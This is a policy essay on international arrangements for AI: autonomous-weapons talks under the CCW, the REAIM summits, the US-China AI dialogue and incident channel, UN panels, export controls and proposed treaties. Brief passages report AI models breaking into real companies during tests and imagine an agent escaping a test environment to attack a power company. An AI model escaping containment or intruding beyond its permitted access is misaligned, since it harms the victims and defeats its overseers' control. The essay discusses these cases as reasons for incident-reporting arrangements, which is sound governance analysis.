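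Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or even to confirm that they carried them out, so people outside the government may never learn how a review went. Only a minority of parties have described a standing procedure. Australia has tried to improve this by holding expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons. It submitted a paper about the meetings to the UN talks in 2024, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. States can compare review methods without revealing how any particular weapon works, so such meetings are probably the easiest improvement available.

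### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. It has five so far, including one that bans blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over. In 2021 the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022). In 2023 they told it more specifically to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument (CCW, 2025).

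This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group did not, although CCW (2025), a working paper from that November, described the draft as a sufficient basis for fulfilling the mandate. The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin (2026) that progress was urgently needed. He also expected states to miss the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for a binding agreement.

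The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and thinks Russia and the United States had already greatly weakened the report.

On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. Under the timetable they brought to the November review conference, experts would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol by the end of that year.

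#### What each side wanted

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, 16 November, and kept out observers, including the European Union. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the other parties got around this by meeting informally. Russia rejected negotiations of any kind, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to them. Russia had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

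The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines the month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. In 2024, however, it had joined Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others in proposing draft articles that would prohibit some autonomous weapons on the basis of existing law. The United States therefore seems to object more to new legal obligations than to written limits.

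Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

Some US allies took a middle position or one closer to Washington's. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument", although both had signed the October call for a strict mandate. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

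China's support for a ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than it appears. In a 2022 working paper, it favoured banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them by traits that included being impossible to switch off and evolving by themselves beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under the ban.

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

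The majority gave way over about two days. Løvold records these versions of the mandate:

| When | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
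| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. A day earlier, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) had quoted the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that states could not leave "with empty hands". The fear of leaving without a deal explains most of the concessions. The talks required consensus, and Russia could accept having no agreement, so it could wait for the other side to give way.

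The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the result could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News. Thöni told AFP that the next talks would have to settle which weapons humanitarian law already prohibits and which ones states could regulate instead (Blick, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre*, 2026).

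Campaigners saw the mandate as a defeat. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states that are serious about such rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

The Swiss reading is right when the new mandate is compared with earlier ones, because the experts' task has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument. But that took five years, and the 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate". The campaigners' reading is the better guide to 2028, because Russia and the United States can still block a binding text and have no new reason not to. The experts would probably be most useful if they produced a complete draft that willing states could adopt in another forum.

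### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly is another forum, and no state has a veto there. Its resolutions are recommendations, so states can adopt them more easily than binding rules but can also ignore them more easily.

Austria introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 states supported it, according to the ICRC. A second resolution, in 2024, led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Later in 2025, 156 states voted for another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, while the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The 2026 resolution received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

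These votes overstate the support for a treaty. A government can vote for more discussion without wanting to be bound, and only 98 states at the November conference were open to negotiating a binding instrument. That would still be plenty to start negotiations. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it by majority vote within days. But Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted the same way would probably also lack Russia and the United States.

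A separate series of resolutions covers military AI in general, including software that only advises commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored resolution 79/239 in 2024 and resolution 80/58 in 2025. The second called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, planned for June 2026. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) described the exchange as a chance to revive flagging interest. Such an exchange cannot adopt rules, but it lets smaller states question those buying these systems and keeps military AI on the UN's agenda while the weapons talks are stalled.

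In 2025, a third resolution, 80/23, addressed the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The states that supported it have no nuclear command systems to change, so they are asking nuclear-armed states to prevent accidents that would harm countries without nuclear weapons.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

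The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and researchers attend alongside governments. Each summit has produced a voluntary text.

The Hague summit's *Call to Action* in February 2023 was mostly a statement of principles. It warned that an army that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind its enemies, while one that adopts it without enough testing may cause harm by accident. According to RSIS, more than 50 states endorsed the text, including the United States and China. It let each government decide which mistake was worse, so few could object to it.

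In Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, which comes closest to telling defence ministries what to do. The REAIM text invites states to:

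- assess the risks of a system before deploying it, and update the assessment as the system or the battlefield changes;
- test systems in proportion to their risks, and tie each one to the uses for which it passed its tests;
- carry out legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI;
- keep records that investigators can follow, with a way to report incidents;
- share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments with other states, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

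It also recommends that software advising commanders support human judgement rather than replace it. This covers programs that Article 36 reviews may miss and that the campaigners' proposed weapons treaty would leave out. If every army followed the list, each country would be taking a measured approach, with the limits on each system depending on its test results.

The list has many loopholes, though. States would share information only "where consistent with national security", and legal reviews need only follow a state's existing obligations and procedures. The text also leaves out three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that the REAIM process had set up: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help states that lack them.

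Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Ukraine, which is using drones in a war, and three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan). The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

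#### Why the United States and China stayed out

Dawn reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some delegations reluctant to sign any joint agreement. RSIS adds that the two sides were then arguing over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of American technology companies, and that relations between Washington and Beijing were worsening. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, thought some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even voluntary ones.

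The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, but that is a poor explanation for refusing to endorse *Pathways to Action*. A state that endorsed it would give up no weapons and could keep secret whatever it wanted, so it would lose almost nothing if a rival ignored the text.

These explanations come from delegates and observers, not from the US or Chinese government. Afina's fits China reasonably well, since China accepted the general principles of 2023 and then declined both of the more specific texts. It fits the United States less well, since the United States endorsed two texts and refused the third after a change of president. The later US offer of optional guidelines in Geneva suggests that it still accepts voluntary norms in principle, so the quarrel with Europe and a general dislike of international commitments probably mattered more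 than the document's contents.

Dropping the nuclear passage did not win US support either. The United States had accepted a voluntary version of the commission's nuclear recommendation in Seoul, but it did not endorse a later text that left out nuclear weapons entirely. This counts against RSIS's view that the recommendation failed because nuclear-armed states reject any conditions on their arsenals.

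By late February no state had offered to hold a fourth summit. RSIS recommends that any future summit work on putting the existing documents into practice instead of producing more. That seems right, because over three texts in three years the advice has become more detailed while fewer states have been willing to endorse it. The remaining members would learn more from a joint exercise in reviewing one simple weapon than from a fourth text.

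### The Political Declaration and the nuclear statement

The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, to test systems throughout their life cycles, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before publishing the final version in November 2023.

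By late 2024 the declaration had 58 endorsers, not including China and Russia. It is still the only text on military AI in general that the United States drafted and led, so the United States has more reason to follow it than anything agreed in A Coruña. But a political declaration depends on its sponsor's support, and American enthusiasm has faded. The Pentagon has since insisted on using Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", whereas the declaration was meant to get armed forces to accept some practices that the law does not clearly require. The other endorsers can still use it as a checklist.

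On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this statement in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. Neither government defined human control or offered a way to verify it.

The statement on nuclear weapons still appears to stand. President Trump's agreement with Xi in November 2026 extends the promise to major military strikes of any kind, and it would be odd for either government to accept the wider promise while abandoning the narrower one. But both promises cover only the decision to strike, not the warnings that inform it, so a president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from a machine would still be in control as the two governments define it.

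The United States and China could improve on this without inspections. Each could tell the other which parts of its warning system use AI, in general terms, and how its officers would confirm an alarm by other means. That would reveal less than a weapons inspection, and each country benefits if the other's alarms are reliable.

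## Existing arrangements for general-purpose models and chips

No treaty limits the general-purpose models that companies sell or publish, or the chips that train them. Governments have set up a US-China dialogue, a UN scientific panel, several voluntary codes, and export control groups that predate modern AI. None of these can make a developer stop, but some could still support restraint. Most lack something specific, such as a definition, a right of access or one government's consent.

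### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main risks, including out-of-control AI agents and non-state hackers, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls on chips and chipmaking machines were not on the agenda.

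China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

At the end of Xi's state visit that week, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side:

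| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference could matter because, although Washington uses SI to mean all AI, a channel for "SI incidents" would be very narrow if the term were read in its usual sense.

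Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

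Bessent expected the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He told an audience in New York that the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was less keen, and had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

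It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Xi and Trump talked for an hour on the 19th, three days after the Commerce Department restricted overseas chip rentals. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, but does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

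The one result Bessent announced concerned military AI, and he described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first description would cover every drone strike, but the second might cover only the start of a war. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither, only Xi's general statement that AI must remain under human control.

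Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), consultant George Chen suggested that both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade.

### What the Cold War lines did

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. They might, however, make each government more transparent to the other, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. She thinks the Cold War record can help judge their prospects, although both the technology and the rivalry are different now.

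The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to install a direct line. It carried typed text, which gave each side time to translate a message and think before replying.

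The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft to help it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. His message gave Soviet commanders a harmless explanation for aircraft that they might otherwise have taken for the start of an American attack, even though the hotline didn't limit any weapons.

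The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement restricted how American and Soviet warships behaved without reducing either fleet. The ships had been following each other so closely that some collided. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks, and to signal before dangerous manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met privately every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

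The September agreement has a hotline but no equivalent of the rules at sea. Such rules for AI might require developers in both countries to seal off hacking tests from the internet and to mark their agents' traffic so that a victim can tell whose agents they are. These rules would address accidents like those of summer 2026, when American models broke into real companies during tests.

Suppose an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American servers. A quick warning, with enough technical detail to shut the agent out, might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But a government that had launched the attack on purpose could send the same warning, so it would be more convincing if it came with logs and if earlier warnings had proved true.

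Johnson knew where his own aircraft were in 1967, but a president would learn of a runaway agent only after a company had noticed it and told officials, so a company that was slow to do either would delay use of the channel. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting the theft of a model's weights, for example, would reveal a security failure to the rival most likely to exploit it. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a danger to party rule as well as to international security, so Beijing may want to discuss incidents that Washington would consider free speech.

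Crisis lines between the United States and China have worked badly. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the phone. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese strategists have argued that such lines let American forces take more risks near China's coast. The phone calls of 2001 and 2023 support the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

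To be useful, the AI channel needs at least:

- a shared list of incidents to report, with examples;
- duty officers in both capitals who can reach companies as well as the armed forces;
- a legal duty on developers to tell their own government quickly;
- routine test messages, which Washington and Moscow sent every hour;
- a private meeting every year to review what each side reported and what it left out.

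None of this would reduce either country's capabilities. The duty officers are the most urgent, because the channel came out of talks between economic officials, and a finance ministry is poorly placed to receive a warning about a drone. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They should probably connect the two systems, since officials may not know at first whether a runaway program is civilian or military.

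### What the United Nations can do

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, both limited to non-military uses. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year. They can describe risks but not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

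The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings with companies and researchers. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, but the meeting cannot adopt rules.

The scientific panel on climate change is a hopeful precedent for the AI panel. Governments set it up in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and signed a framework convention in 1992. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while the AI panel depends on published research, and companies have not released their most capable models. The panel would need access to those models, or at least to confidential test results, to warn governments of a danger before the public encountered it. It would also need to issue short warnings between its annual reports.

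On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so most of the work will fall to his successor.

American opposition is a bigger obstacle than the change of leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but said after the September summit that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The Assembly could adopt a framework without American consent, but the United States, which has the strongest developers, would then ignore it.

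The panel could propose a common definition of a serious AI incident, a more modest step that Washington might tolerate. The US-China channel lacks one, as do most of the voluntary agreements that include incident reporting. Governments could adopt a scientific definition in their own arrangements without accepting any UN authority over their companies.

### Smaller groups of states and companies

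Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

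The alerts are the most valuable part because they could connect companies directly. If one developer's agents learn to escape a common type of test environment, every other developer needs to know that day. But a promise to share alerts means little until the signatories agree on what to report and how fast. The phrase "where appropriate" is even weaker, because it lets each company decide whether outsiders should test its models.

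Britain wants a broader arrangement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

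The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because it includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union, and is much smaller than the General Assembly. But it works by consensus, and Stan notes that Washington has asked the group not to govern AI. Human control is the easiest part to agree on. Xi publicly calls for it and Trump has reportedly accepted it for major military actions, though governments can all accept the phrase because nobody has said what it requires.

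Disclosure and independent checks would require more of everyone, including Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain is therefore asking other countries for checks that its own law does not impose. A short British law on incident reporting would impose little burden and make the proposal more convincing.

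Britain has a stronger claim to lead on testing. Its AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 the network's members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

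The institutes have tested the same models together to find out whether they get the same results. An international limit on a model's abilities would depend on this work. Such a limit would be useless if, for example, British and Japanese tests produced different results on whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

The network has no right of its own to see an unreleased model and no power to delay its release, and China is not a member. Inviting Chinese testers to a joint exercise on an open-weight model would be a good start, because the weights are already public and nobody would have to reveal a secret. It would also give the US-China dialogue a concrete task, in line with Bessent's wish to exchange testing practices.

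In October 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, publishing their capabilities and limits, and protecting their weights. Since 2025, the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected companies' answers to a common questionnaire about the code.

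The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but nobody checks their answers. Having auditors confirm a few answers each year would be a cheap improvement. Six American companies have already agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so the G7 would not need to create a new profession, though it would need the companies' permission to use the auditors' findings.

### Export control groups and the Russian veto

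Four groups of supplier states coordinate their export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, including chips and software. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. China, Taiwan and Israel are not members.

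An item gets onto the Wassenaar list in four steps:

1. A member proposes it, with a technical description precise enough for an exporter or a customs officer to apply, such as a processing speed.
2. Experts from the members discuss it over the course of the year. They consider whether buyers can get the item outside the group, whether states can control its export effectively, whether the description is clear and objective, and whether another group already controls it.
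3. The members decide at an annual meeting, usually in December. Every member has to agree.
4. Each member writes the new control into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. No member can veto another's sale.

The secret weights of a leading model might pass the experts' tests, since only a few companies have them. Open weights would fail, and the Wassenaar lists exempt software that is already public. Wassenaar controls could therefore help prevent the spread of closed models, but not of open ones.

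A control on hacking tools shows how hard it is to put software on an export control list. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain products connected with "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers protested that it would also cover the tools and reports they used to fix flaws. The members rewrote the control in 2017. The United States published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect only in March 2022. A control on AI models that find software flaws would have the same problem, because defenders need these models too.

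Even an uncontroversial listing takes about a year, and each member then needs time to change its law. METR's time horizon for AI systems doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. If that pace continued, a threshold based on what a model can do would be badly out of date before it took effect. Thresholds for chips and chipmaking machines last longer because hardware improves more slowly.

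Russia has blocked most new listings since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Many of the other members' controls target Russia, so it has little reason to approve more. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and changing its rules would also require Russia's consent.

Like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have adopted the same controls separately. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, after talks with the United States. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and let exporters ship these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. A year later the European Union added items to its common control list that Russian opposition had kept off the Wassenaar list. The United States imposed its limits on AI chips as national measures from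 the start.

This method is faster, and it can include Taiwan, which most international bodies exclude. It works well for advanced chipmaking machines because a handful of countries make nearly all of them. It would not work for AI models, since China is outside the group and publishes the best open ones. The method also has no shared secretariat, so if one country is slow to change its law, its companies can take the sales that others have given up.

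The Australia Group is a better prospect for controlling closed AI models built specifically to design pathogens or toxins. It has more than 40 members, not including Russia or China. It already controls some equipment for making DNA, along with software that designs genetic sequences for that equipment to build, and its members could extend these controls to such models. General-purpose models would be much harder to cover because nearly all of their uses have nothing to do with weapons.

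### New agencies and treaties built from old parts

In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country would first regulate its most advanced developers, with risk assessments, approval before large training runs, reports on data centre activity, and checks before release. The agency would harmonise these national rules and certify that they met a common standard. Under the chip agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

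Belfield's agreement would supply chips to states that regulate their developers and withhold them from states that don't, much as the nuclear treaty offers states help with peaceful technology if they accept inspections. This would give a middle power that wants to build data centres a strong reason to comply. The agreement would also replace the US government's shifting licensing decisions with a published standard, which would be fairer to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

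The agreement would put much less pressure on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the chips, so nobody could easily threaten to cut the United States off from them. China is building its own supply, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as seeing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best American chip China may buy. The Chinese government is already turning these chips down, so an offer of them will not persuade it. The agreement would therefore mainly limit the further spread of advanced AI, and Washington and Beijing would need another reason to restrain themselves.

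Belfield's agency could start before the chip agreement exists. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had already inspected some nuclear projects when its role greatly expanded under the treaty. The network of safety institutes could begin similarly by comparing its members' national rules and publishing the differences. Certification would need a permanent staff, a right to see confidential records and, eventually, Chinese participation.

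The alternative is a framework convention, in which a first treaty states aims and establishes regular meetings and a secretariat, and later protocols add specific obligations for the states that join them. Supporters usually have the ozone treaties in mind. Governments agreed in 1985 on a convention that required very little, and two years later added the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

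Two features of the Montreal Protocol would suit an agreement on AI. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members can also tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members. A limit on training compute would need a similar rule, because the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve.

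But a framework can also end up with few binding commitments. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets. The talks on autonomous weapons also take place under a framework convention, and its consensus rule has delayed a new protocol. The parties to an AI convention would need to settle its voting rules at the start, before they knew which proposals those rules would help.

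The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, has a framework convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defence. Its members could add rules on testing or incident reports for civilian models, but China has not signed it and would be unlikely to join a treaty based on democracy. A worldwide convention would have to come from the UN General Assembly.

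The existing bodies could therefore take on different parts of the work:

| Proposal | Existing body best placed to carry it | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that certifies national rules | The network of safety institutes | Legal powers, permanent staff and China |
| A chip agreement | The states that make chips and chipmaking machines, acting outside Wassenaar | American willingness to follow a common standard |
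| A framework convention | The UN General Assembly | A major AI power willing to join |
| A protocol on incidents | The US-China channel, later joined by the Paris Call's signatories | A definition of an incident |
| Export limits on biological design models | The Australia Group | A clear technical description |

The incident protocol looks like the easiest arrangement to agree on. The United States and China have already accepted the idea, and each would gain from warnings even if it barely trusted the other. The protocol would also help with harder agreements, because a record of prompt and accurate reports would give each government some evidence that the other keeps its word. That evidence would be limited, since a country can report its accidents honestly and still hide a training run.
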